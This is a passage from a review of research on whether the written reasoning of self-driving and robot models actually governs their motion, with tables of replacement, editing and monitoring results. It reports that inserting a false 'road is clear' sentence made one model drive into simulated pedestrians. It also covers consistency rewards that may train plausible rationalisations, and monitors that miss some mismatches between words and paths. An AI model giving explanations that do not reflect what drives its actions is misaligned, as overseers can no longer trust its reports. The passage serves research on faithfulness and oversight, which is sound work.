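Nguyen and colleagues at Uber ran an agreement test and a replacement test on the same models in June 2026. They built scenes in the CARLA driving simulator, each with one thing to react to: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Three language models labelled each text by what it meant for the car's speed, and their majority vote almost always matched a person's labels in a check of 200 texts. The scoring was lenient. For example, "maintain speed" from a near standstill counted as an intention to accelerate.

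ORION's words and actions agreed 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement varied much more, falling to 13% when the vehicle was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking its lane. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such falls to timing. The vehicle brakes early and is soon barely moving, while the text still calls for braking. The rule then classifies the vehicle as holding its speed and records a mismatch.

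For the replacement test, they first reinserted each model's own text using the same procedure. The predicted paths stayed the same, apart from differences of under 2 millimetres in ORION, so the procedure itself did not disturb the models.

They then took a text that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty street. They also tried the same words in random order, and a text of the same length that only repeated "depicts", an ordinary word that appeared in all of ORION's texts on this street.

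| Text inserted into ORION | Mean change in predicted distance after 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Text it wrote before braking | −0.437 m |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.429 m |
| "Depicts", repeated | −0.846 m |

Shuffling destroyed the meaning but barely changed the effect, and the repeated word almost doubled it. In a larger set of runs, three repetitions of "depicts" lengthened the path by 0.23 metres, while 150 repetitions shortened it by 3.7 metres.

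When the researchers inserted a text that gave a clear reason to stop, such as a pedestrian in the lane, an animal or a red light, ORION predicted a slightly longer path when it should have predicted a shorter one. When the car drove on these predictions, its average speed rose from 6.45 to more than 8 metres per second. The words can therefore influence ORION, but not through their meaning. Its agreement was high because its words and actions responded separately to the same scene, as they did at the made-up traffic lights.

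Alpamayo 1.5 responded in the direction the text called for. On the same empty street, a sentence telling it to stop for a stationary car shortened its predicted path by 0.391 metres at the two-second mark, and a sentence about a clear road lengthened it by 0.083 metres. The sentence about the car shortened Alpamayo-R1's path by only 0.066 metres.

These small shifts add up when the car drives. With the sentence about the stationary car inserted at every step, Alpamayo 1.5 was 2.1 metres behind its normal position after 2 seconds, 10.2 metres after 4 seconds and 20.1 metres after 5.9 seconds. Each prediction started from the lower speed that resulted from the previous one, and the inserted sentence then prompted more braking.

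On a suburban road, the model got stuck in all four trials while writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying the road was clear, the model completed the route every time. Its reasons for stopping were therefore probably false but faithful, like the remark about the wax apple.

### When the words override the camera

Nguyen and colleagues then placed obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting a sentence with a claim that the road was clear and an instruction to accelerate. They ran four trials with each obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 had stopped every time when using its own reasoning.

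| Obstacle | Trials in which the inserted sentence caused a crash |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The paper concludes that the words can override what the camera shows when an obstacle is visually minor, but not when it dominates the picture. The difference between the two pedestrian positions could easily be chance, but the difference between pedestrians and the car is more convincing. If all three obstacles were equally likely to lead to a crash, all seven crashes would have involved pedestrians only about 1% of the time. However, a car differs from a pedestrian in more than visual prominence. Testing large and small vehicles at several distances would separate the effect of size from the effect of obstacle type.

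These crashes show a risk of making a car follow its reasoning. If Alpamayo 1.5 wrongly wrote that the road was clear, the car could fail to brake. ORION faces less of this risk, but only because the meaning of its reasoning has so little effect on its driving.

The researchers warn that their measurements for Alpamayo are probably upper bounds. Its developers trained it on real footage, so the unfamiliar look of CARLA may have weakened the influence of its cameras and thereby increased the influence of its words. They expect the direction of the effects to hold on real roads, but not their size. The warning does not apply to ORION, whose training data came from CARLA.

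### Changing the meaning on real footage

In an October 2026 study, Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested the Alpamayo models on 349 real driving events from an NVIDIA dataset, the kind of footage the models were built for. They also tested AutoVLA on this footage, and both AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from another dataset, DriveLM.

They edited each model's own reasoning, measured how far the path moved and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For an edit T,

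Δ(T) = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after a paraphrase, original path),

where D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, Δ is 0.6 metres. A negative value means that the edit moved the path less than the paraphrase did.

One language model wrote the paraphrases and the changed decisions. Another, from a different developer, classified the original decisions and checked that the rewritten ones had changed. To allow comparison between driving models, the table gives each result as a percentage of the distance the model's path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras. That distance was 3.28 metres for Alpamayo 1.5.

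| Model and footage | Text deleted | Text replaced by filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

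AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's sentence moved its path no more than a paraphrase did, but all three edits that changed the stated decision had a clear effect. Alpamayo-R1 responded to only one of the three, which again suggests that the newer Alpamayo 1.5 depends more on what it writes.

D measures the size of a change in the car's path, but not its direction. If an experimenter changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and the car braked, D would still be large. The results are good evidence that changing the sentence's meaning affects Alpamayo 1.5's path, but not that the path matches the new sentence.

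Manalu and colleagues ran the left-right agreement test mentioned earlier on unedited outputs. The full results also include a second dataset for AutoVLA and the older Alpamayo model.

| Model and footage | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 66 of 74 | – |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
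| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA did well on the NVIDIA footage too, so a difference in datasets doesn't explain the result. But its path hardly changed when the researchers inserted a decision from another scene. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, so an instruction to turn left can lead to both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left without one causing the other.

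The two research groups used different tests, but each found that the model whose text agreed most with its driving responded little to the text's meaning. In both studies, Alpamayo 1.5 showed less agreement but responded more to the meaning of its text.

### Bends in the road

The left-right count has a weakness of its own. Manalu and colleagues took the side from the path's endpoint and describe no correction for the shape of the road. A car that simply follows a bend ends up to one side of its original heading. After a distance s on a gentle bend of radius R, the sideways shift is about

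s² / (2R).

At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, that puts it about 4.1 metres to the side of its original heading. A nudge around a parked truck may be only a metre or two, so a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can easily end up to the right of that heading.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a case like this in Alpamayo 1.5's output. The model wrote that it would nudge left because a trash bin stuck out into the lane. The car did move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the lane curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, and the endpoint method would count this as a contradiction.

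Yu and colleagues labelled 150 of the model's outputs by hand. They judged the reasoning reliable (accurate, safe and coherent) in 100. In 74 of those, the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. An automated judge, Claude Opus 5.5, wrongly flagged 15 of these 74 as mismatches when it had only the raw coordinates, and 4 when it also had positions relative to the lane. The 74% is not directly comparable with Manalu and colleagues' 46% (71 of 155), because it includes easier statements, such as keeping the lane, and excludes outputs with unreliable reasoning.

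Curvature would have to be very common to explain the whole left-right result. Suppose the road determines the side at random in a share f of the scenes, and the path follows the words 90% of the time in the rest. The expected agreement is then

0.5f + 0.9(1 − f).

Because of chance variation, a true rate of up to about 54% could plausibly produce the observed 46%. The formula gives 54% only if f is 0.9, meaning that the road would determine the side in nine scenes out of ten. That is possible only if nearly all the statements were about small nudges.

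The typical endpoints for "left" and "right" are also only 0.01 metres apart. If "left" moved each path a metre to the left and "right" moved it a metre to the right, they would be about 2 metres apart. Bends spread the endpoints out, but they shouldn't cancel a consistent movement if both groups of scenes have similar roads. However, with only 155 widely scattered endpoints, chance could hide a 2-metre gap. A car could also nudge around a truck and return to the centre of its lane within 6.4 seconds, which would leave no shift at the endpoint.

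So the count is a poor measure of whether Alpamayo 1.5 carries out its stated nudges. A better one could come from the same researchers' test in which they changed "left" to "right" in a scene. The road stayed the same, so subtracting one path from the other would remove the effect of the bend. If they reported the sideways difference with its direction, it would show whether the car's path shifts to the side named.

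### Removing the truck from the picture

Manalu and colleagues also edited the scene instead of the words, by removing the object that a model had given as its reason:

1. They extracted the object from the model's text, such as a stopped truck.
2. Detection and segmentation software marked it in every camera frame, and people corrected the marks.
3. An image-editing model filled in the background and removed shadows and reflections.
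4. The researchers discarded edits that left evidence of the object, such as the red glare of a removed car's taillights.
5. The driving model received the new pictures and generated new reasoning and a new path.

They prepared edits for 157 objects that Alpamayo 1.5 had cited, 164 that Alpamayo-R1 had cited and 104 that AutoVLA had cited. In their new reasoning, the models never treated the removed object as still present. This suggests that their references to objects depend on what the cameras show.

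The paths did not always change when the stated reasons did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. The truck therefore had little effect on the path, although the model had given it as the reason.

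Manalu and colleagues compared the new texts and paths by inspection and gave examples rather than a failure rate, so their results do not show how often this happens. Even if the text and path changed in matching ways, that would not show what role the words played, as with the bread test for the apple robot.

Mayumu and colleagues' results with damaged images have the same limitation. They blurred Alpamayo-R1's front camera images and covered a tenth of the picture. In 221 of 265 runs, both the text and the path changed, and they classed these responses as faithful. But the damage could have changed the two independently. The model also gave different explanations when rerun on 88 of the 100 unaltered clips, so some of the text changes would probably have occurred without any damage. The 38 runs in which the path changed but the text stayed the same are more informative, because someone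 monitoring only the text would have missed the change.

### Two verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5

Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning "strongly causal", while Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and behaviour in the models they tested as weak. Their measurements are closer than their conclusions. In the simulator, the sentence about a stationary car shortened the path by 0.391 metres at two seconds, which corresponds to extra braking of

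2 × 0.391 / 2² ≈ 0.20 metres per second squared.

If that braking continued for 6.4 seconds, the end of the path would move by about 4.0 metres and the average point by about 1.3 metres. On real footage, rewriting the decision moved the end by 2.1 metres and the average point by 0.64 metres. The comparison is rough because the edits on real footage also included changes of direction, but it suggests the words had about twice as much effect in the simulator. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' warning about upper bounds.

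The rest of the disagreement is mostly about how the two papers judged the size of the shift. Nguyen and colleagues found that it was about one standard deviation of their measurements, and they let it build up over a drive until the car was 20 metres behind. Manalu and colleagues looked at a single prediction and compared the shift with the effect of blanking all the cameras. A driver who suddenly went blind would change course far more than one who received a wrong instruction, so 19% of that effect could still matter a great deal on the road.

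A third study, *When Reasoning Helps Action*, supports the view that the words affect braking, using 888 simulated drives in scenes rebuilt from real footage. The researchers steered Alpamayo 1.5 towards accurate reasoning, as they had done with DeepThinkVLA. In one scene, the model had written that it should accelerate through a green light, although it was turning left and its own arrow was yellow. With the corrected sentence, the car slowed towards a stop.

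On the 300 hardest clips, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. On all 888 clips, it fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, which could be chance. The fall on the hard clips probably wasn't due to how the researchers chose them. They picked clips where the uncorrected model drove far from the human driver's path, and a model that does unusually badly once tends to do better on a second run. But a control method that wrote four texts and used the best one also had a second run, and its collision rate stayed at 15.33%.

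Wagner and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion. When they hid the written reasoning from Alpamayo 1.5's path decoder, the model's average driving score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 out of 10. Similarly, Manalu and colleagues found that deleting the text had almost no effect. In Foutter and colleagues' terms, the reasoning was not functional in these scenes, but it may still have been faithful.

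Wagner and colleagues also made the reasoning more random until it became nonsense, and the driving score fell only moderately. But nonsense contains no manoeuvre for the car to follow, and two quite different paths can receive the same score because it measures driving quality.

Their most surprising result came from carrying out the stated actions directly, using a simple model of how a car moves. This improved the driving of eight of the ten models they tested but made Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 drive worse. These two models' paths were better than their stated plans, so a closer match between path and plan would not automatically make the cars safer.

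The studies also tested different decisions. Nguyen and colleagues' edits to Alpamayo concerned only speed, and *When Reasoning Helps Action* examined braking most closely. Manalu and colleagues' left-right count concerned only steering. Alpamayo 1.5's words may affect whether it slows down, while its steering may depend mainly on its cameras. In that case, "I'm slowing for the stopped car" would be a better guide to the cause of its behaviour than "I'm nudging left for the truck". Manalu and colleagues' edits covered both speed and steering, but they pooled the results. Separating the results would test this explanation on real footage.

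## Training and checking robots so that the words govern the motion

Developers have tried several ways to tie a robot's motion more closely to its words. A robot can try several movements in simulation and keep one that fits its plan. Developers can also reward motion that matches the words during training, choose better reasons to train on, or run a monitor that compares a car's words with its path as it drives. Most of these methods measure agreement between words and motion, which can be high even when the words have no effect on the motion, as with the made-up traffic lights.

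### Trying ten movements and keeping one that fits

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a model on ten familiar tasks in simulation. Its written plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the arm did not carry them out. In one example, the plan called for the alphabet soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

Their method, SEAL, needs no further training. It adds a check while the robot runs:

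1. The model writes its plan, the steps it has completed and the step it has to do next.
2. It generates ten possible series of movements for that step, and a simulator works out where each would lead.
3. GPT-4o receives a picture from the start of the task, a picture of each predicted result and the text of the step. It judges whether the result fulfils the step.
4. The robot carries out the first series that GPT-4o approves.

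Success on familiar tasks rose by 8%, to between 94 and 97%. SEAL also beat earlier methods by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar skills, such as putting a new pairing of objects in a basket. When the researchers changed the background and camera viewpoint, it succeeded 45% of the time, over 17% ahead of the next-best method.

SEAL can only choose among the movements the model proposes, so it cannot help if all ten are wrong. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, especially when something blocks the view of the gripper. The researchers predicted each result with an exact copy of the simulated world, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

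Robot B, which reaches for the apple in 95% of attempts whatever it writes, shows what this kind of selection does. Suppose it writes "take the cup, because it holds the only food". If the ten attempts are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, the chance that at least one attempt goes for the cup is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The robot would now take the cup in 40% of such runs instead of 5%, although its policy still ignores the sentence. The words affect which movement the robot carries out, but only through the judge.

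The judge also checks only the result of the step. "Take the cup, because it is blue" would get the same verdict as the sentence about food, so SEAL does nothing to make the stated reason true or faithful.

### Rewarding the match during training

*From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) moves a similar check into training, so that the robot needs only one attempt when it runs. The model, CoRAct, describes a movement in text and gives a waypoint, the spot in the camera image where the gripper should end up. In training, it generates several candidate movements for each scene. A candidate gets a higher reward the more closely it follows the written movement, and the closer the gripper is to the waypoint in a predicted picture of the result. The network that predicts the picture doesn't receive the text, so it can't just draw the gripper at the written waypoint.

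However, the text in this stage comes from annotated demonstrations, and a program derived both the movement and the waypoint from the demonstrator's arm motion. Following the words therefore means copying the demonstrator, so a network that copied well while ignoring the words would also earn the reward. Another experiment provides better evidence. Without further training, CoRAct carried out reasoning supplied by a more capable outside model in unfamiliar situations, which suggests that the words can steer it.

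NVIDIA rewarded a driving model for matching its own words, as *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes. After learning by imitation, the model generates several pairs of reasoning and path for each scene, and training favours the pairs that score above the group's average. The reward has three parts:

- **Reasoning:** Another model compares the text with a reference explanation and scores it from 0 to 5.
- **Consistency:** A program converts the path into simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour stated in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match. Otherwise it is 0, including when the program cannot interpret the text.
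- **Path:** The model loses reward for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky motion.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Consistency | Reasoning score | Path error | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
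| Rewards for reasoning and consistency | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| The same, with a safety reward | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Training a robot to explain itself well can make its explanations match its actions less often. In the second row, the explanations improved by almost half, but they matched the driving less often than before. Adding the consistency reward reversed the decline and brought the path closer to the human driver's. In one scene, the model had written that it would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway. After training with the consistency reward, the path completed the sequence.

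*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem outside robotics. Models trained with rewards for marking the right object in a picture sometimes marked it after reasoning about a different object. The paper's remedy also includes a consistency reward.

Many developers reward only the outcome. In *RoboAlign* (2026), half the reward is for the right format and half is for the share of the action's tokens that the model gets right before its first mistake. This encourages reasoning that helps the model choose the right action, but reasoning that helps for some reason unrelated to its meaning gets the same reward.

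The consistency score of 0.85 should be treated with some caution, because a simple rule of this kind is a poor judge of whether words and path match. Yu and colleagues reconstructed NVIDIA's rule from its description and applied it to 100 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5. It missed 17 of the 26 mismatches that people had found, though the reconstruction may differ from the original. Training a model against such a rule would also tend to leave the mismatches that the rule cannot detect.

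The reward also doesn't remove the bypass. In Alpamayo-R1, reinforcement learning adjusts paths that the language model writes as tokens, but the car follows the path from the separate path decoder, which still has access to the camera images. Any link that training creates between the words and the written path affects the car's motion only if it carries over to the decoder.

### Five checks on one explanation

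Foutter and colleagues argue that matching the final action is too weak a standard, because the steps before it may be wrong or unconnected. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, such as "yield, keep lane", and then a path:

picture → scene → justification → decision → path.

They define faithfulness by what happens when an experimenter overwrites one of these steps. If o is the picture, z₁ the scene description, z₂ the justification, z₃ the decision and a the path, then for the decision the definition requires

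p(a | do(z₃ = "turn right"), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃ = "turn right").

"Do" means that the experimenter sets the decision instead of letting the model write it. The picture does not appear on the right-hand side, so it cannot further influence the path. If the experimenter overwrites an earlier step, the model must write the later steps again from the new text, and the path must follow from them.

No planner that needs a camera for the geometry can fully meet this definition, including their own. It is also impractical to train on directly, so Foutter and colleagues check whether five pairs fit together:

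- the picture and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

The last pair covers a case the others could miss, in which the path fits the label "yield" but the car never makes the full stop that the justification describes.

An unfaithful planner could pass all five checks by writing a coherent explanation and computing its path without using that explanation. Foutter and colleagues also offer a proof that any faithful planner must pass, given a judge that never errs, but the proof seems to assume that each step follows sensibly from the one before. A car that always turned left after writing "turn right" would satisfy the definition by intervention, since the words would control the path, but it would fail the fourth check. The wax apple is a similar case, because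 a false description of the scene produces the action. The checks therefore test for accuracy and good sense as well as faithfulness.

### A critic called Pinocchio

Before building anything, Foutter and colleagues compared an Alpamayo model's outputs on 200 driving samples before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the reasoning had changed and whether it fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which path was closer to the human driver's. Sideways error fell most reliably when the reasoning had improved, but paths also often improved when the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

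The researchers then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge the five pairs. They collected 40,000 examples, drawn equally from four sources: annotations by Google's Gemini, the planner's own output, records with one part swapped in from another scene, and records in which Gemini had planted a contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled every pair as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 records, its labels agreed with the majority of four people 87 to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio, a smaller model trained on these labels, reached a balanced accuracy of 87%. Its lowest score was 78%, for judging whether the justification followed from the scene.

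The planner's reward combines the path error, a check of the format and the sum

log P₁ + log P₂ + log P₃ + log P₄ + log P₅,

where each P is the critic's probability that a pair is consistent. One bad contradiction costs more than several mild doubts. With natural logarithms, five pairs at 0.7 add up to −1.8, while four at 0.9 and one at 0.01 add up to −5.0.

The planner was trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Gemini scored the explanations, which counted as consistent only if they passed every check.

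| Reward in training | Consistent overall | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path error | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| A judge model's comparison with the reference | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Own words make own path more likely | 25.0% | 5.55 m |
| Own path less likely with swapped words | 43.9% | 4.20 m |
| Path error, format and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio gave the highest consistency, with slightly higher path error. Its lead over the judge model came from the path checks. The judge model scored higher on whether the description matched the picture, 76.9% to 69.2%. Pinocchio's lead was smaller on American scenes, 64.8% to 62.4%.

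For a harder test, the researchers took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini edit a hazard into each, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a vehicle on the wrong side of the road. Gemini then judged whether each planner's reasoning and path both responded to the hazard and matched each other. The planner trained with Pinocchio passed in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. Both scores are very low, and the difference, about five scenes against three, could easily be chance.

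The separate scores are more informative. In the Pinocchio planner, the path responded properly in 21 scenes, but the reasoning clearly identified the hazard and an intention to react in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path reacted without a clear explanation. Unless Gemini scored ordinary variation as a reaction, the planner could probably still react usefully to hazards without relying on its stated reasoning, even after training for faithfulness.

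### Could these rewards produce better rationalisations?

A consistency reward depends only on the finished words and path. A planner can earn it by changing the path to fit the words, or by changing the words to fit the path it was going to take anyway. It can do the second even though the words come first, because it can predict its own path from the same picture. The words would then be a rationalisation that matches the motion better than before.

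Some of the figures suggest that agreement between the text and the path can rise even if the text doesn't determine the path. A reward based only on path error increased consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%, probably because the text already described what a sensible driver would do and training moved the path closer to that, whether or not the path depended on the text.

Gemini generated the explanations that the planner first learned from. Its input included the human driver's path and speed, which it was instructed not to mention in the justification. Gemini also labelled the critic's training examples and scored the final test. This adds to the concern, because a planner trained this way might learn to write whatever Gemini rates as convincing, and that would raise its test score.

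Two of the planners in the table earned a reward for depending on their words. One reward was based on the difference

log p(a | o, z) − log p(a | o),

which is large when the planner's own text z makes its own path a more likely. But the text could do this without its meaning playing any part, much as a repeated word changed ORION's path. This planner ended up with lower consistency than the one trained by imitation alone.

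The other reward compared the probability of the path after the planner's own text with its probability after text that called for a different manoeuvre, so the training included a replacement test. The planner's consistency was 43.9%, almost the same as with path error alone, but consistency only measures whether the text and path agree. Foutter and colleagues did not report how changing the text affected the finished planners' paths, so the swapped-text reward may have made the words matter more without raising the consistency score.

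Rewarding consistency could therefore produce better-matched rationalisations, and none of these scores rules that out. It is encouraging that Alpamayo 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning, responds more to the meaning of its text than the older Alpamayo-R1, although the two may differ in other ways. A proper test would be to edit the same model's text before and after consistency training and compare how far the path follows the edits.

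### Choosing reasons that help predict the action

Another approach changes the reasons a robot learns from. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues developed R&B-EnCoRe, which keeps the reasons that best help a model predict the demonstrated action.

They start with several kinds of text for each demonstration, such as a plan, a list of visible objects and an explanation of the next move, and combine them at random. One model learns two jobs from these texts: to write reasons and then act, and to write reasons for an action it already knows. For each demonstration, the model proposes several reasons in hindsight, and each receives the weight

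w = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o) / q(z | o, a).

The numerator is the probability that the model would write reason z before acting and then take the demonstrated action a. The denominator is the probability that it would write z if it were given the action first. A reason that the model is likely to write only when given the action therefore gets a low weight. The researchers sample one reason per demonstration, with probability proportional to its weight, and train a new model on the result.

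This is a sensible response to the problem of reasons written in hindsight, and it improved performance on several kinds of robot. Compared with training on every kind of text, it raised success on a simulated arm from 78.6% to 79.5% with half as much text. A navigation score for legged and wheeled robots rose from 19.6 to 39.4, and the collision rate in a driving test fell from 0.38% to 0.30%.

The filter tended to keep short descriptions of the movement and the gripper's position, and to drop explanations of why the robot should make each move. A person who asks the robot "why?" would want those explanations. The filter is also fairly coarse. When the researchers added subjective remarks about the weather to the navigation data, about 37% of the texts it kept still contained them.

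The results don't show that the words govern the motion. In one set of trials on a real arm, the researchers had the robots act without writing anything. With unfamiliar target objects, the robot trained on selected reasons succeeded in 69 to 77% of trials, compared with 31 to 38% for the one trained on every kind of text. Since neither robot wrote anything during these trials, the benefit came from training, as it did with reasoning dropout.

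### Monitors that compare words and path

If training leaves some mismatches, a monitor could catch them before the car acts. Yu and colleagues built several monitors for Alpamayo 1.5 and tested them on the 100 outputs whose reasoning people had judged reliable. The best design projects the planned path onto a detailed map and calculates how far the car would be from the centre of its lane at each moment. A judge model receives these distances, the car's speeds and the written reasoning, and scores how well the motion matches the reasoning on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

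| Monitor | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule reconstructed from Alpamayo-R1 | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Lane positions, judged by Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |
| Lane positions, judged by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane positions, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |

Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Of the judges the researchers timed, only Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, came close to that speed, and nearly half its alarms were false. A car may not need to check every plan, since each one covers several seconds. With a smaller judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

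False alarms would probably be a bigger problem on ordinary roads, because the researchers had chosen their scenes for variety. The Opus monitor caught 81% of mismatches and wrongly flagged 5.4% of matching plans. If only 2% of plans were mismatched, the share of correct alarms would be

0.02 × 0.81 / (0.02 × 0.81 + 0.98 × 0.054) ≈ 0.23.

About three alarms in four would then be false.

Mismatched paths were unsafe more often than matched ones (seven of 26, compared with two of 74). The Opus monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatches, along with 18 safe paths. It missed the two unsafe paths that matched the car's words. Even a perfect consistency monitor would miss those two, because the car was doing what it had written.

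The monitor also depends on the reasoning being reliable. People had already removed the 50 outputs with unreliable reasoning, which the system cannot yet do while the car is driving. Without that step, the monitor might approve a dangerous path because it matched mistaken reasoning, or flag a sensible path because it did not.

### When the words are wrong

When a robot's words govern its motion, errors in the words also affect the motion. In the simulator tests, a false sentence saying the road was clear led Alpamayo 1.5 to hit pedestrians it would otherwise have stopped for. The model's own explanations often contain errors too. In Yu and colleagues' full set of 150 outputs, 43 explanations relied on something that was wrong or that the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle "ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane.

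The case for letting the words govern the motion is still good. Only seven of the 150 explanations called for an unsafe manoeuvre, while 17 of the paths were unsafe. A car that competently did what it wrote might therefore have planned fewer unsafe paths, although the details of a safe manoeuvre can still be wrong. SEAL's results also support this, since its model planned more reliably than it moved. An error in the words is also easier to deal with than an error in a bypass around them, because an engineer can find it in the log, and a person or a more capable model can correct the text and expect the robot to respond.

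One argument for limiting the words' influence is that they are least reliable in difficult situations. People judged 61 of 75 explanations for keeping the lane reliable, but only 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 8 for yielding. Written decisions also leave out detail that the path may need, which may be why Alpamayo 1.5 drove worse when researchers carried out its stated actions directly. The Pinocchio planner's path responded to at least nine hazards without a clear explanation, and the planner might have missed them if it could react only to hazards it clearly described.

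A compromise would be to have the words determine the manoeuvre but let camera input slow or stop the car regardless of the words. If the words wrongly described the road as clear, the car could still brake for an obstacle its cameras had detected. The car would also have to record when camera input had triggered the braking. Otherwise, its language model might generate an unrelated reason for an emergency stop. None of these studies tested such a design, and it would need careful testing because braking for a nonexistent obstacle can also cause a crash.

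## What people believe when a robot explains itself

A supervisor or passenger who hears a robot's reason must decide whether to step in based only on what the robot says, how it moves and their past experience with it. They cannot edit its text or blank its cameras to test the reason. Researchers have studied such decisions for years, mostly with robots that had no language model, and have used "trust" to mean three different things.

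### Trust, reliance and prediction

Three measures of how people respond to a robot are stated trust, reliance and prediction. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the robot, usually as a rating on a scale. Reliance is behavior such as following the robot, accepting its plan or not pressing the stop button. Prediction is whether people can tell what the robot will do next. People may predict a robot accurately without trusting it, for example if they have watched it drop every cup.

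People don't always notice changes in their own trust. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, measured supervisors' trust indirectly by giving them a second task to do at the same time. Explanations had an effect at first, but it faded over repeated trials, and the supervisors' survey answers did not reflect the change.

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its actual reliability warrants, so an experimenter can measure it only by keeping track of when the robot was right. Suppose the robot is right in a share π of cases, and people accept a share r of its right actions and a share w of its wrong ones. The share of accepted actions that are wrong is then

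(1 − π)w / [(1 − π)w + πr].

Suppose people follow a robot 75% of the time when it is right (r = 0.75) and 54% of the time when it is wrong (w = 0.54). If the robot is right half the time, it is wrong in 42% of the cases where people follow it. If it is right 95% of the time, that share falls below 4%, although people behave identically. Because the share depends on the robot's accuracy, it is better to report r and w separately. An explanation that raises both makes people more compliant but no better at judging whether the robot is right.

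In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) call the goal "justified trust", in which people's confidence matches what the robot can do and they have enough information to understand its behaviour.

### Watching a robot open a medicine bottle

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured both people's stated trust in a robot and how well they could predict its actions. The robot opened medicine bottles, some with safety caps, using two components. A planner had learned from 64 human demonstrations which sequences of pushing, twisting and pulling tend to open a bottle. A touch model predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

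The researchers divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. Four groups also received an explanation. All participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle, and predicted its actions in a new video without an explanation.

| Explanation | Stated trust, compared with no explanation | Prediction, compared with no explanation |
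|---|---|---|
| Live display of the planner's steps | Higher | Better |
| Live display of the forces | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both displays | Higher | Better |
| Written summary after the video | No significant difference | Better |

The written summary is the closest of these to a spoken reason. It listed the key actions, such as pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times. People who read it predicted the robot's actions better but did not trust the robot more, so measuring only trust would have shown no benefit.

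Edmonds and colleagues stress that the explanations that best foster trust need not correspond to the components that contribute most to performance. Their data support this, with the qualification that the planner alone and the touch model alone did about equally well over five bottles, and the two together beat either. The touch model did better than the planner on the bottle with the hardest lock, which the robot had to pinch, yet displaying the forces did not increase trust.

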